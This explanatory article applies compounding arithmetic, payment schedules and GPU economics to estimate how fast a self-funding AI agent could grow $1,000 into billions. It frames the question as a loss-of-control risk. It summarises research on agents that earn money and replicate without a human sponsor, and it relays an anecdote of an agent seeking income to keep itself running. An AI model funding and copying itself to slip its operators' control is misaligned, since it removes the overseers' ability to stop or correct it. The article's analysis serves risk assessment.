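# How long it takes to compound thousands of dollars into billions: doubling times, reinvestment and return on capital

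## The question, and how many doublings a million-fold takes

Money compounds when its owner reinvests the gains, so that they earn gains of their own. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have begun to apply this arithmetic to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to do long pieces of work on a computer with little supervision. Suppose an agent starts with a few thousand dollars, sells its work, and spends the income on more computing power or more running copies of itself. To hold billions, it has to multiply its money about a million-fold. Whether that takes weeks, months or years depends on a few quantities that anyone can check.

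The question comes from worry about losing control of AI systems. Somebody pays for nearly every AI system that runs today, and can stop paying. A misaligned system, one pursuing aims its developers did not intend, would escape that check if it could earn enough to cover its own costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that could sustain themselves "without a fixed human sponsor" and might keep running after their operator had lost interest or disappeared. The paper concedes that there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods in realistic conditions. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a similar threat model in 2024 and, according to the summary on Longterm Wiki, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying at scale.

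The speed of growth matters because it determines how long others have to notice it. At any steady rate, growing from $1,000 to $1 million takes as long as growing from $1 million to $1 billion, since each is a thousand-fold increase. An agent that went from $1,000 to $1 billion in 30 days would spend about 15 days above $1 million, where a bank, a cloud provider or a tax office might start to ask questions. If it took 20 years, it would spend ten years above that level.

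### The loop

The agent has some money, its stake. It spends part of the stake on compute, either renting processors or paying a model provider's usage fees, and uses that compute to run itself for longer or start more copies. The copies do paid work. The agent settles its bills from what customers pay and adds whatever remains to the stake. A cycle is one round of this loop, from spending the money to having the proceeds ready to spend again.

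Qu and colleagues divide the process into an economic loop and a replication loop. In the economic loop, the agent earns, stores and spends money, and it can fund itself if its expected revenue covers its running costs. In the replication loop, it waits until its capital exceeds the price of setting up another copy, then buys a new place to run and installs itself there. They call this reproduction rather than scaling because each new copy can also earn money and copy itself. Speeding up a single agent eventually reaches a limit, but the population can grow exponentially for as long as the work lasts because its growth is proportional to its size.

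How the copies share money affects the count. Qu and colleagues sketch arrangements in which every copy keeps its own wallet, all copies use one wallet, or each copy passes a slice of its surplus to the developer. The lineage's stake is the sum of its wallets, regardless of who holds the keys. The agents can't reinvest the developer's slice, so it earns them nothing more.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a miniature version of this process, a network of software agents that a human starts once with a single server. The network then buys more servers with its own funds, guided only by economic settings that each new server inherits from its parent. The test ran the real program against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market. It can show that the buying and copying steps work together, but not that outside customers would pay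 enough to sustain them, because a replica market has only the demand that its builders put into it.

Live attempts have run into trouble over payment. On iLands, a platform where agents must pay for their own computing power, 173 agents were dormant in September 2026 because they had run out of money, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. They were a small fraction of the more than 89,000 agents the company counted on the platform in early October, but that count doesn't show how many of the others were earning anything.

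One developer claimed that an AI agent, after he told it that its owner had died, looked for income to keep itself running and won about $5 in prizes in 30 hours. OhmyNews relayed the claim in *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, but nobody appears to have verified it. If the claim is true and the agent had no costs, it earned $4 a day, and at that constant rate it would take about 685,000 years to earn a billion dollars. Getting there much sooner depends on whether each additional dollar spent on compute brings in more than a dollar, and on how often the agent can repeat the purchase.

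### What counts as the stake

The stake is the money the system holds and can invest, after subtracting its debts. Public discussion of fast growth is usually about revenue, run rate or valuation instead, and any of these can be very large while the stake is small or negative.

First Brands, an American maker of car parts, is an example of revenue without a stake. The firm reported net annual sales of about $5 billion. When it went bankrupt in September 2025, it declared $12 million in its bank accounts and more than $9 billion in liabilities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The cash was less than one day's sales, and a company with so little cash and so much debt cannot pay for its next cycle. Prosecutors have charged the founder and his brother with defrauding lenders. The indictment alleges falsified financial statements, so the sales figure may be unreliable too. National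 Law Review's *First Brands After Conversion* notes that both men pleaded not guilty and that the charges remain allegations. In September 2026 a judge moved what was left of the bankruptcy into liquidation.

The run rate is a month's revenue times twelve. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had an annualised run rate of $47 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives booked revenue of $4.59 billion for 2025, of which $1.16 billion came in the first half, and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Booked revenue for the twelve months to June 2026 was therefore about $19.7 billion, well under half of the May run rate. This gap is normal for a company growing very fast, because its last month is far above its average month. But as Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* warns,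 a run rate extrapolates from a recent period and can overstate growth if that period was unusually strong. An agent that earned $10,000 in its best month has a run rate of $120,000 but may have a stake of only $300.

Valuation is even further from money in hand. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October 2026, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. That drop took no cash from the company. The same prospectus shows that an accounting loss can also differ greatly from a loss of money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside that half-year's revenue. Most of the loss came from marking up notes that convert into Anthropic's shares, which had risen in value. The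 operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, against roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy compute. Almost all of the money it had raised came from investors. An agent that has to fund itself differs in this important respect, because its capital can grow only from what it keeps of its own sales.

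### Counting the doublings

The doubling time is how long the stake takes to double at its current rate of growth. The number of doublings between two sums depends only on their ratio. For $1,000 to become $1 billion the ratio is a million, and if n is the number of doublings, then:

2^n = 1,000,000

n = ln(1,000,000) / ln(2) = 13.816 / 0.693 = 19.93

Here ln is the natural logarithm. As a check, ten doublings multiply a sum by 1,024, so twenty multiply it by 1,024 × 1,024, or 1,048,576, slightly more than a million.

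To turn doublings into time, the simplest case is a stake that grows continuously. Write K for the stake and g for its growth rate, so that in each small moment the stake gains g times its own size. Then K grows from its starting value K₀ as

K(t) = K₀ · e^(g·t)

and a million-fold growth needs e^(g·t) = 1,000,000. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = 13.816 / g

If g is 0.10 per week, the time is 138 weeks. The units of t follow the units of g, so reading this answer in months would overstate the time by a factor of about four.

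An agent does not really grow continuously. It buys compute, works, waits for customers to pay and buys again. When the stake grows by the same fraction in every cycle, the number of cycles for a million-fold is

cycles = 13.816 / ln(1 + growth per cycle)

With an assumed growth of 10% per cycle, this gives 145 cycles. Growth of 50% gives 34, and growth of 100%, which doubles the stake each cycle, gives 19.93. The calendar time is the number of cycles multiplied by the length of one. At 10% a cycle, an agent whose cycles last a day needs less than five months, while an agent whose cycles last a month needs twelve years.

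Because of the logarithm in the formula, raising an already high return saves relatively few cycles. Quadrupling growth from 100% to 400% per cycle cuts the number of cycles only from 19.93 to 8.6. At high returns, shortening the cycle therefore saves more time than raising the return by the same factor. At low returns the two have nearly the same effect, since going from 1% to 2% per cycle almost halves the total time, as halving the cycle length would.

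### The rule of 72

Most people who estimate doubling times in their heads use the rule of 72, dividing 72 by the percentage growth per period to get roughly the number of periods to double. At 6% a year it gives twelve years, which is very nearly right. Luca Pacioli described the rule in 1494 without deriving it, according to *How the Rule of 72 Can Provide Guidance to Advance Your Wealth*, an article in the American Statistical Association's magazine *Chance*.

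The exact doubling time is ln(2) / ln(1 + growth). For small growth, ln(1 + growth) is close to the growth itself, so the rule's numerator would be about 69.3. Using 72 instead corrects for the gap at rates near 8%, and 72 divides evenly by 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The gap widens as the rate rises, which makes the rule less accurate for claims about AI agents, since these tend to involve much higher rates than savings accounts do.

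| Growth per cycle | Cycles to double, exact | Cycles to double, rule of 72 | Cycles for a million-fold, exact | Cycles for a million-fold, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.7 | 72 | 1,388 | 1,435 |
| 8% | 9.01 | 9.00 | 180 | 179 |
| 25% | 3.11 | 2.88 | 62 | 57 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.44 | 34 | 29 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 20 | 14 |
| 300% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 10 | 5 |

At 1% per cycle, the rule slightly overestimates the doubling time. Above about 8%, it underestimates it. At 100%, the rule gives less than three quarters of a cycle, but an agent needs a whole cycle to double its money. Above roughly 20% per cycle, the exact formula is worth the extra few seconds.

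The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant and that all the growth stays invested. Changing the numerator does not correct the estimate when either assumption fails.

### What each deadline demands

The formulas can also be used in reverse, to calculate the growth rate implied by a claim that an agent could go from $1,000 to $1 billion by a certain date.

| Time for a million-fold | Growth required | Doubling time | The same rate kept up for a whole year |
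|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 58% a day | 1.5 days | 10^73-fold |
| 90 days | 17% a day | 4.5 days | 10^24-fold |
| 1 year | 3.16 times a month | 18 days | a million-fold |
| 5 years | 26% a month | 3 months | 16-fold |
| 6 years | tenfold a year | 3.6 months | tenfold |
| 20 years | doubling every year | 1 year | two-fold |

The last column helps check whether the upper rows are plausible. A stake that grows 58% a day reaches $1 billion after 30 days and a quadrillion dollars after 60, which is several times what the whole world produces in a year. Growth like that has to stop soon, so anyone who claims to reach $1 billion in 30 days needs to explain why it would stop only after that point and not at, say, $40,000.

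The monthly growth rates in the table are easy to underestimate because they compound. Growth of 26% a month comes to nearly sixteen-fold over a year, whereas simply adding the monthly rates would give an increase of only 312%. The agent has to sustain this growth for five years.

Anthropic's revenue has grown at about the pace the six-year row requires. It was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express, which is growth of 9.4 times and then 11.9 times. A stake that grew at that average pace would increase a million-fold in a little under six years. But the comparison makes the agent's task look easier than it is, because the figures measure revenue rather than the value of a stake, and because outside investors paid for the growth. The company made an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024 and $8.06 billion in 2025, and a self-funding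 agent with those accounts would have gone out of business in its first year. The pace may not last, since Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing a slowdown in the third quarter of 2026, though he expects growth to pick up again. Tenfold a year is thus something like a record for a company with nearly unlimited access to other people's money, and the rows above it assume that an agent with no such access grows faster.

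### Why the starting sum matters so little

A larger starting sum helps a self-funding AI less than one might think, though readers of such scenarios often focus on where its first money would come from. Starting with ten times more money saves log₂(10), or 3.32, doublings. An agent needs 19.93 doublings to reach $1 billion from $1,000, 16.61 from $10,000, 13.29 from $100,000 and 9.97 from $1 million.

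A million is six factors of ten, so starting with ten times as much money cuts the time by one sixth. That saves five days on the 30-day path and ten months on the five-year path. Raising the target has a similarly mild effect, since an agent that must reach $5 billion instead of $1 billion needs 2.3 more doublings. Small changes in the growth rate matter more than either. If the doubling time rises from three months to four, a five-year path takes more than six and a half years, and making up the lost time would require about thirty times as much starting money.

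All of this assumes that the stake grows at the same rate at every size. Fixed costs can make a business hopeless with $1,000 but comfortable with $10,000, and in that case the larger stake is worth much more than a head start of 3.3 doublings.

### Slow phases take most of the time

Growth at one constant rate is a convenience. A more realistic path has fast stretches and slow ones, and the total time is the sum of all the doubling times, one after another:

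T = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀

If the first ten doublings take one week each and the next ten take 13 weeks each, the agent goes from $1,000 to about $1 million in ten weeks, then needs another 130 weeks to reach $1 billion. The second ten doublings take 93% of the 140 weeks.

Someone who extrapolated from the first ten weeks would forecast a billion dollars in week 20, but the agent would get there 120 weeks later. The slowest stretch matters most in any forecast, because making the first ten doublings instant would save only ten weeks, the same as cutting each slow doubling from 13 weeks to 12.

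The stake grows 100% a week in the fast half of the doublings and about 5.5% a week in the slow half. The plain average of those rates is 52.7% a week, which would finish twenty doublings in 33 weeks. That average is wrong because it gives the two rates equal weight, when the agent spends thirteen times as long at the lower one. The twenty doublings actually take 140 weeks, so the correct average is one doubling every seven weeks, or growth of 10.4% a week. This average gives the right finishing date but hides the difference between the two halves, since the stake does not grow at that rate in any week.

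It also doesn't show the order of the phases, which may matter more than the total to anyone hoping to notice in time. Halfway through, in week 70, the agent that began fast holds about $25 million, while an agent with the same two phases in reverse holds about $42,000. The second agent stays under $1 million until week 130 and reaches $1 billion in week 140.

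## The return on each cycle and the length of the cycle

An agent's growth per cycle depends on the return it earns on the money it spends, the share of its capital it spends, and the share of the profit it keeps.

### Growth in one cycle

Suppose an agent starts a cycle with a stake K. It spends a share f of the stake, the deployed share, and holds the rest in reserve. The return per cycle, r, is the profit divided by the money spent, before fixed costs, so the cycle produces a profit of r·f·K. The agent keeps a share b of this profit, its reinvestment rate, and the remainder goes to taxes or to an owner. At the start of the next cycle it holds

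K + b·f·r·K = K · (1 + b·f·r)

Suppose an agent with a stake of $1,000 spends 75% of it in a cycle (f), earns 50% on that spending (r) and keeps 80% of the profit (b). The agent spends $750 and receives $1,125. Of the $375 profit it keeps $300, so its stake grows to $1,300. The growth factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 1.30, so the stake grows by only 30% although the agent earns 50% on its spending.

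If every cycle lasts c days, the time for a million-fold growth is

T = c × 13.816 / ln(1 + b·f·r)

The agent in the example needs 53 cycles, but would need 34 if it spent its whole stake each time and kept all the profit. The reinvestment rate applies only to profits, since the whole loss from a losing cycle comes out of the stake. The right value of f therefore depends on how often cycles lose money.

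Under nearly the same rule in corporate finance, growth equals the reinvestment rate times the return on capital. Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, illustrates it with a company that earns $120 a year, or 12%, on $1,000 of existing projects. The company puts $100 of this, or 83.33%, into new projects that also earn 12%. Its earnings rise by $12, or 10%, which equals 83.33% times 12%. In the agent's terms, b is 83.33%, r is 12% and a cycle lasts a year.

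Damodaran also calculates that if the return on all the projects, old and new, rises from 12% to 13%, earnings grow by $23, or 19.17%, almost twice as fast as at a steady 12%. But $10 of that increase comes from the higher return on the old projects and happens only once. If the return stays at 13%, growth the following year is 83.33% of 13%, or 10.8%. A young agent that is still learning to price its work would have a similar burst of growth while its return was rising.

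The return also depends on which capital is counted. Damodaran subtracts a firm's cash when he calculates its return on capital, so his figure measures the return only on the money used in the business. Applying such a return to a whole stake, including its idle reserve, overstates growth. The f in the agent's formula corrects for this.

Robert Higgins of the University of Washington set out the best-known version of the rule in 1977 as the sustainable growth rate, the fastest a firm can expand its sales without issuing shares or changing how heavily it borrows. Carlson explains in *Business Growth and Liquidity* (2018) that Higgins multiplied four ratios: profit per dollar of sales, sales per dollar of assets, assets per dollar of the owners' money, and the share of profit the firm retains. A firm that grows at any other rate has to change at least one of them. The third ratio is 1 for an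 agent that cannot borrow, because its assets equal its own money. Cycle length affects sales per dollar of assets, because money that completes twelve cycles a year supports about twelve times the sales of money that completes one.

### From margin to number of cycles

Sellers usually quote a gross margin, m, the share of revenue left after the costs that rise with each sale. The return per cycle divides the same profit by the spending instead of the revenue. A job that sells for $100 and costs $50 has a margin of 50% and a return of 100%. In general

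r = m / (1 − m)

and if the agent spends its whole stake and keeps all the profit, its growth factor is 1 / (1 − m), or one divided by the cost share of revenue. The number of cycles for a million-fold is then 13.816 / −ln(1 − m).

| Gross margin | Return per cycle | Cycles for a million-fold | One-day cycles | One-week cycles | One-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 269 | 9 months | 5.2 years | 22 years |
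| 20% | 25% | 62 | 2 months | 14 months | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 100% | 20 | 20 days | 4.6 months | 20 months |
| 80% | 400% | 8.6 | 9 days | 2 months | 8.6 months |
| 90% | 900% | 6 | 6 days | 6 weeks | 6 months |

These are the shortest possible times for each margin, since they leave out fixed costs, taxes and reserves. The price of compute largely determines which margins an agent could reach. The fastest times in the table also require implausibly high demand. An agent with a 90% margin and one-day cycles would begin its sixth day with $100 million, spend all of it on compute, and have to sell $1 billion of work that day.

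Margin and return are easy to confuse. Someone who reads an 80% margin as an 80% return would calculate 23.5 cycles instead of the correct 8.6. The opposite error makes growth look faster than it is. If an agent earns a 50% return but its promoter calls it a 50% margin, the promoter will calculate 20 cycles when the agent needs 34.

### How long the money is away

A cycle usually lasts much longer than the work itself, because it runs until the agent can spend the proceeds. The corresponding figure for a company is the cash conversion cycle, the number of days between paying suppliers and collecting from customers. Farm Credit Canada, a lender to farm businesses, gives the example of a firm that holds three months of stock, waits 60 days for customers to pay and takes 15 days to pay its own suppliers, for a cycle of 90 + 60 − 15 = 135 days. For an agent, unfinished work and compute credit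 that it has bought but not yet used are kinds of stock.

A long cycle can ruin a profitable business. When sales surge, a company has to pay for goods and workers quickly, but most of its customers may not pay for 30 days or more. The Edward Lowe Foundation's *How to Analyze Cash Flow to Find Your Ideal Growth Rate* warns that a firm that hasn't planned for this gap could have to close. An agent that took on twice as many jobs this month as last would likewise have to buy twice as much compute with the receipts from last month's smaller sales.

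Churchill and Mullins (2001), in *How Fast Can Your Company Afford to Grow*, turned this into a formula for the self-financeable growth rate, the fastest a company can expand its sales using only the cash those sales bring in. Fowler (2021), in *Three levers to generate more cash in business*, works through their example company, Chullins Distributors. It has annual sales of $2,000 and spends $1,200 on goods and $700 on operating expenses, which leaves $100, or five cents per dollar of sales.

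Chullins holds its stock for 80 days and then waits 70 days for customers to pay, which makes a cycle of 150 days. Churchill and Mullins don't subtract the 30 days that suppliers wait for their money from the length of this cycle. They allow for it when they work out how much cash a dollar of sales needs:

- The goods cost 60 cents, and Chullins is out of pocket for 120 of the 150 days, so they count 60 × 120/150, or 48 cents.
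- Operating expenses are 35 cents. Chullins pays them evenly through the cycle and so is without the money for half of it on average, which makes 17.5 cents.

Each dollar of sales therefore requires 65.5 cents and generates five cents, enough to fund growth of 7.63% per cycle. With 365/150, or 2.43, cycles a year, the self-financeable growth rate is 18.58% a year. If Chullins grows any faster without outside money, it will run out of cash even though it makes a profit on every sale.

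Multiplying the growth per cycle by the number of cycles leaves out compounding. With compounding, the annual figure would be 19.6%. The difference is small for a distributor but would be enormous for an agent that grew 50% every three days.

At 7.63% per cycle, Chullins would need 188 cycles, or 77 years, to grow a million-fold. Fowler describes three ways to speed this up. Collecting from customers four days sooner and holding stock for six fewer days would shorten the cycle to 140 days and raise annual growth to 20.15%, reducing the time to 71 years. Trimming the cost of goods by one cent per dollar of sales and operating expenses by half a cent would raise annual growth to 24.54% and reduce the time to 59 years. Raising prices by 1.5% without losing customers would raise annual growth to 24.15% and reduce the time to 60 years.

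Cutting costs had a much larger effect than collecting faster because it raised profit by 30%, while faster collection shortened the cycle by only 7%. In proportion to the size of the change, the two work about equally well, as they do whenever the return per cycle is small.

### How fast customers' money arrives today

An agent that sells online would probably depend on somebody else's payment schedule. Stripe, for example, processes card payments for other businesses. According to its *Receive payouts*, money from a card sale in the United States becomes available after two business days. That averages three calendar days if sales come in evenly through the week, since weekends don't count. In the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, the wait is seven calendar days at first and three business days later. Bank payments take longer because customers' banks are more likely to return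 or reverse them. A standard direct debit from an American bank account takes four business days, and a bank transfer in dollars takes five.

New sellers wait longer for their first payout. Stripe typically makes it available seven days after the first successful payment, but the wait can be 14 days in certain industries and 30 in countries like Brazil. Stripe uses this delay to limit its own risk and does not waive it. The delay happens once, so on a path of 34 three-day cycles, a first wait of 14 days postpones reaching $1 billion by only 11 days.

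Stripe's faster *Next-day settlement* covers the United States, the United Kingdom and much of the EU, and makes weekend sales available on Monday. For a fee, Stripe also offers instant payouts, which usually arrive within 30 minutes, though new users are not immediately eligible. An American seller can receive up to ten instant payouts a day of at most $9,999 each, or $99,990 in total. An agent that started with $1,000 and earned a 50% return in one-day cycles would reach that limit after about ten of its 34 cycles, when its stake was around $67,000. If it then went back to three-day cycles, the instant payouts would have saved it about three weeks.

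Freelance platforms are slower. Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers, bills hourly work weekly and releases the money ten days after the week ends. Freelancers therefore wait ten days to be paid for work done on Sunday and 16 days for work done on Monday, and the average wait is 13 days. Upwork halves the ten-day wait for freelancers it rates among its best, provided the client doesn't dispute the hours. For fixed-price work, the client has 14 days to approve the result or ask for changes, and Upwork then holds the money for another five days to protect against fraud. Payment can therefore take up to 19 days from submission, and longer if the client wants revisions.

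Business customers often expect an invoice and 30 days to pay it. An agent that bills at the end of each month waits an average of 15 days to bill for a day's work, so it is paid about 45 days after the work if the customer pays on time. App stores cause similar delays because they generally pay developers monthly for earlier sales. But a bitcoin transfer usually confirms within about an hour, so the length of the cycle then depends on how long the work takes and how soon the customer agrees to pay.

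The length of the cycle also depends on when the agent pays its own bills. Many providers of compute and AI models sell prepaid credit. An agent that bought a week's worth at a time and used it evenly would hold each dollar of credit for three and a half days on average, which would more than double a three-day cycle. If the provider billed it at the end of each month and its customers paid within three days, the agent would collect its revenue before paying its costs, and its cash conversion cycle would be negative. It could then grow faster than its own money allowed, until it reached the provider's credit limit. A provider has little reason to extend much credit to a customer with no payment history.

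### One return on different payment schedules

Suppose an agent gets back $1.50 for each dollar it spends and reinvests everything. This 50% return is an assumption chosen to make the comparison easy. Growing a million-fold then takes 34.07 cycles, whatever their length. The table treats each payment delay as the whole cycle, leaving out the time needed to find customers and do the work.

| How the customer pays | Average wait | Time for a million-fold |
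|---|---|---|
| US card, next-day settlement | 1.4 days | 49 days |
| US card, standard settlement | 3 days | 102 days |
| UK or most EU cards, after the initial period | 4.3 days | 146 days |
| Dollar bank transfer | 7.4 days | 8 months |
| Freelance platform, hourly work | 13 days | 15 months |
| Freelance platform, fixed price, slowest approval | 19 days | 21 months |
| Monthly invoice, 30 days to pay | 45 days | 4.2 years |

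The margin is one third of revenue in every row. The agent's skill and prices are also the same in the 102-day and 4.2-year cases.

If the agent keeps only half its profit, perhaps because its developer takes a share of the kind Qu and colleagues describe, its growth per cycle falls from 50% to 25% and the number of cycles rises from 34 to 62. The three-day agent then takes 186 days and the 45-day agent takes 7.6 years, both 82% longer than before. Halving the reinvestment rate would almost double the time at a return of 5%, but add only 47% at 400%, because b is inside the logarithm along with r.

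Real agents might have both kinds of customer. If half the revenue arrives after three days and half after 45, the average delay is 24 days, which suggests 34.07 × 24 days, or 27 months. That is too long, because the agent can reinvest the early money several times before the late money arrives. The daily growth rate g has to satisfy

0.75·e^(−3g) + 0.75·e^(−45g) = 1

where each 0.75 is half of the $1.50 that a dollar of spending brings in. Trial and error gives g = 2.07% a day, so a million-fold takes 667 days, or 22 months. A few customers who pay quickly can help an agent more than the average delay suggests.

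Carlson describes advising the owner of a consulting firm who could take large projects that paid late or small ones that paid sooner at lower rates. An agent can compare such jobs by their growth per day, ln(1 + r) / c, where r is the return and c is the length of the cycle in days. A job that returns 50% after 45 days grows the stake by 0.90% a day. A job that returns 10% after three days grows it by 3.2% a day, and repeating it would multiply the stake a million times in 14 months instead of 4.2 years. A three-day job needs a return of only 2.7% to match the 45-day job, as long as the agent can find another one every three days.

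### Which number to question first

At high returns, an error in the cycle length matters more than an error of the same proportion in the return, because the total time is proportional to the cycle length but depends on the return only through a logarithm. Halving the cycle length halves the total time. To do the same by raising its return, an agent that reinvests everything would have to square its growth factor, which means squaring its costs as a share of revenue. An agent that spends 50 cents to earn a dollar would have to cut its costs to 25 cents, one that spends 20 cents would have to cut them to four, and one that spends ten would have to cut them to one.

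The first thing to check in a claim of high returns is therefore the cycle length. For example, a forecast of million-fold growth in nine days might assume an 80% margin and one-day cycles. If the margin is really 50%, the growth takes 20 days. If the margin is right but customers pay as slowly as they do for hourly freelance work, it takes 112 days. Cycle length is also easier to check from outside than margin, because payment companies publish their schedules and few sellers publish their costs.

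When margins are thin, the margin is at least as urgent as the length of the cycle. An agent that believes its margin is 5% but earns 2% needs 684 cycles instead of 269, and a few refunds or a small rise in the price of compute could account for the difference. If the true margin is below zero, shorter cycles only make the agent lose its money sooner.

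## What compute and agent copies cost, and what they must earn

An agent's margin depends on what it pays for compute and what its copies earn with it. The agent can pay a model provider for each token (a piece of text, about three quarters of a word on average), rent processors by the hour and run a model on them, or buy processors. Buying them costs the least per hour of work but ties up money for the longest.

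### Prices in late 2026

Token fees suit a small stake because the smallest purchase costs less than a cent. Over time a provider's fees have to cover the cost of running the model, so that cost is a rough minimum for the fees. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T* estimates it for a large Chinese model running on Nvidia's B200, a GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI models). A million tokens cost $0.06 if each user receives 72 tokens a second, and $0.16 at 147 tokens a second, because fewer users can share the chips at the higher speed. These estimates use July 2026 prices and assume the largest cloud companies own the chips, at a total cost of $1.73 per chip-hour.

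Suppose an agent calls its model 100 times an hour, and each call processes 50,000 tokens, mostly the record of the job so far. Those 5 million tokens an hour would cost such an owner $0.30 to $0.80, and someone renting the same chips at $5.93 an hour $1.00 to $2.70. Qu and colleagues cite a similar figure, about a dollar an hour, for the cheap model MiniMax M2.5 in certain configurations. They also warn that some agent frameworks use far more tokens and are expensive to run.

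GPU rental prices depend on the buyer. In mid-October 2026, customers of specialist GPU clouds were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same month, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* listed H100s at $3.29 to $4.29 an hour and B200s at $6.69 to $6.99 for anyone who signed up online. Amazon charges more for H100s. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed reserved H100s at $4.72 to $5.19 in August, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives Amazon's price as $5.97. An agent with no negotiating power should expect to pay the advertised price, about 30% more than the average customer pays.

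Renting chips also has a minimum size. The SemiAnalysis model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model computes with, which take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. A B200 holds 180 gigabytes, so the model needs at least five chips and in practice a server of eight. That server costs $53.52 an hour at Lambda's price, so $1,000 would run it for less than 19 hours. An agent with $1,000 would have to run a much smaller model or pay token fees.

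Buying takes far more capital. A server with eight B300s, a newer version of the B200, sells for $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to South China Morning Post listings relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million in China and a markup of five to six times, which implies an American price of only $570,000 to $680,000. Nvidia publishes no list price that would resolve the discrepancy.

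| | Token fees | Rented by the hour | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $1 an hour for a cheap model (April 2026) | H100 $2.74 to $5.97 (October); B300 $7.19 (November) | B300 server $770,000 to $1.2 million (December) |
| Smallest purchase | Under a cent | One chip for an hour, or eight for a large model | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| How long money is away | Until customers pay | Until customers pay, or longer if the agent prepays | Until the hardware has earned back its price |
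| Main limit on growth | Margin and paying work | Margin and paying work | Payback period and depreciation |

### How fast owned hardware can grow

The payback period is the price of the hardware divided by what it earns after running costs. A server that pays for itself in P years earns 1/P of its price each year. If the owner spends all of those earnings on more servers, the fleet grows at a rate of 1/P. Servers also age, so the fleet loses a share δ of its value and earning power each year. The growth rate is therefore at most

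g = 1/P − δ

Even skillful reinvestment can't get around this limit, because the owner can only buy new servers with money the old ones have already earned.

With a payback period of one month, g is 1 per month before depreciation, and million-fold growth takes 13.8 months. With a payback period of one year, it takes 13.8 years. If the hardware in the one-year case lasts four years, δ is 25% a year, which lowers g to 0.75 per year and raises the time to 18.4 years.

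| Payback period | Million-fold, no depreciation | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13.8 months | 14.1 months | 14.0 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 years | 3.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 12 months | 13.8 years | 18.4 years | 16.6 years |
| 24 months | 28 years | 55 years | 41 years |
| 48 months | 55 years | never | 166 years |

Depreciation has little effect when payback is fast but largely determines the outcome when payback is slow. The table assumes that each server's income declines steadily. If each server instead earned its full income for four years and then failed, a fleet with a one-year payback would need only 14.1 years, because most servers in a fast-growing fleet are young.

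Companies disagree about how long GPUs last. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* notes that Nebius, which rents out GPUs, writes its hardware off over four years, while its competitor CoreWeave uses six. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working H100 is worth almost nothing, whatever its book value, if its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output.

Delivery times lower the limit further. If servers pay back their cost in one month but take a month to arrive and start work, the growth rate g must satisfy g = e^(−g). That gives 0.567 per month, so million-fold growth takes 24 months instead of 14. With a one-year payback, the same delay adds only about one year to the 13.8 years that million-fold growth would otherwise take.

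### What hardware earns if it is only rented out

Anyone who owns a GPU can rent it out, so rental income gives a baseline for what the hardware earns without an agent. The table divides each chip's purchase price by the rent it would bring in if it were rented out all year. Single-card prices and rents are October 2026 figures from IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), which cites the price tracker Silicon Data for the rents. The B300 row uses Freedom Bunker's figures.

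| Hardware | Purchase price | Rent per chip-hour | Months of rent to repay the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | $27,000 to $40,000 | $2.82 | 13 to 19 |
| B200 card | $30,000 to $50,000 | $5.93 | 7 to 12 |
| B300 server, eight chips | $770,000 to $1.2 million | $7.19 | 18 to 29 |

The first two rows are too favourable because they leave out the server and network that a card needs. The B200 price is probably also out of date. According to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*, Silicon Data found in September 2026 that used B200s were selling for 158% of their launch price. If the launch price was in the range shown, a B200 bought at that premium would take 11 to 18 months of rent to pay back.

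The B300 server brings in $504,000 a year if customers rent it around the clock. Assuming electricity, space, staff and idle hours take 30% of this, the owner keeps $353,000 a year and recovers the lower purchase price in 26 months. If the server lasts six years, capital grows 29% a year and takes 47 years to multiply a million-fold. If it lasts four years, that takes 66 years, or more than three centuries at the higher purchase price.

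Professional estimates are in the same range. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) models a company that buys Nvidia's GB300 systems and rents them out on contracts of a year or less, starting at $6.75 per chip-hour. It calculates an annual return of 40.7%, or 25.4% if the company gives Nvidia a share of its revenue in exchange for a guaranteed minimum rent. An owner who could keep reinvesting at those rates would need about 40 years at the higher rate, or 61 at the lower, to turn thousands of dollars into billions.

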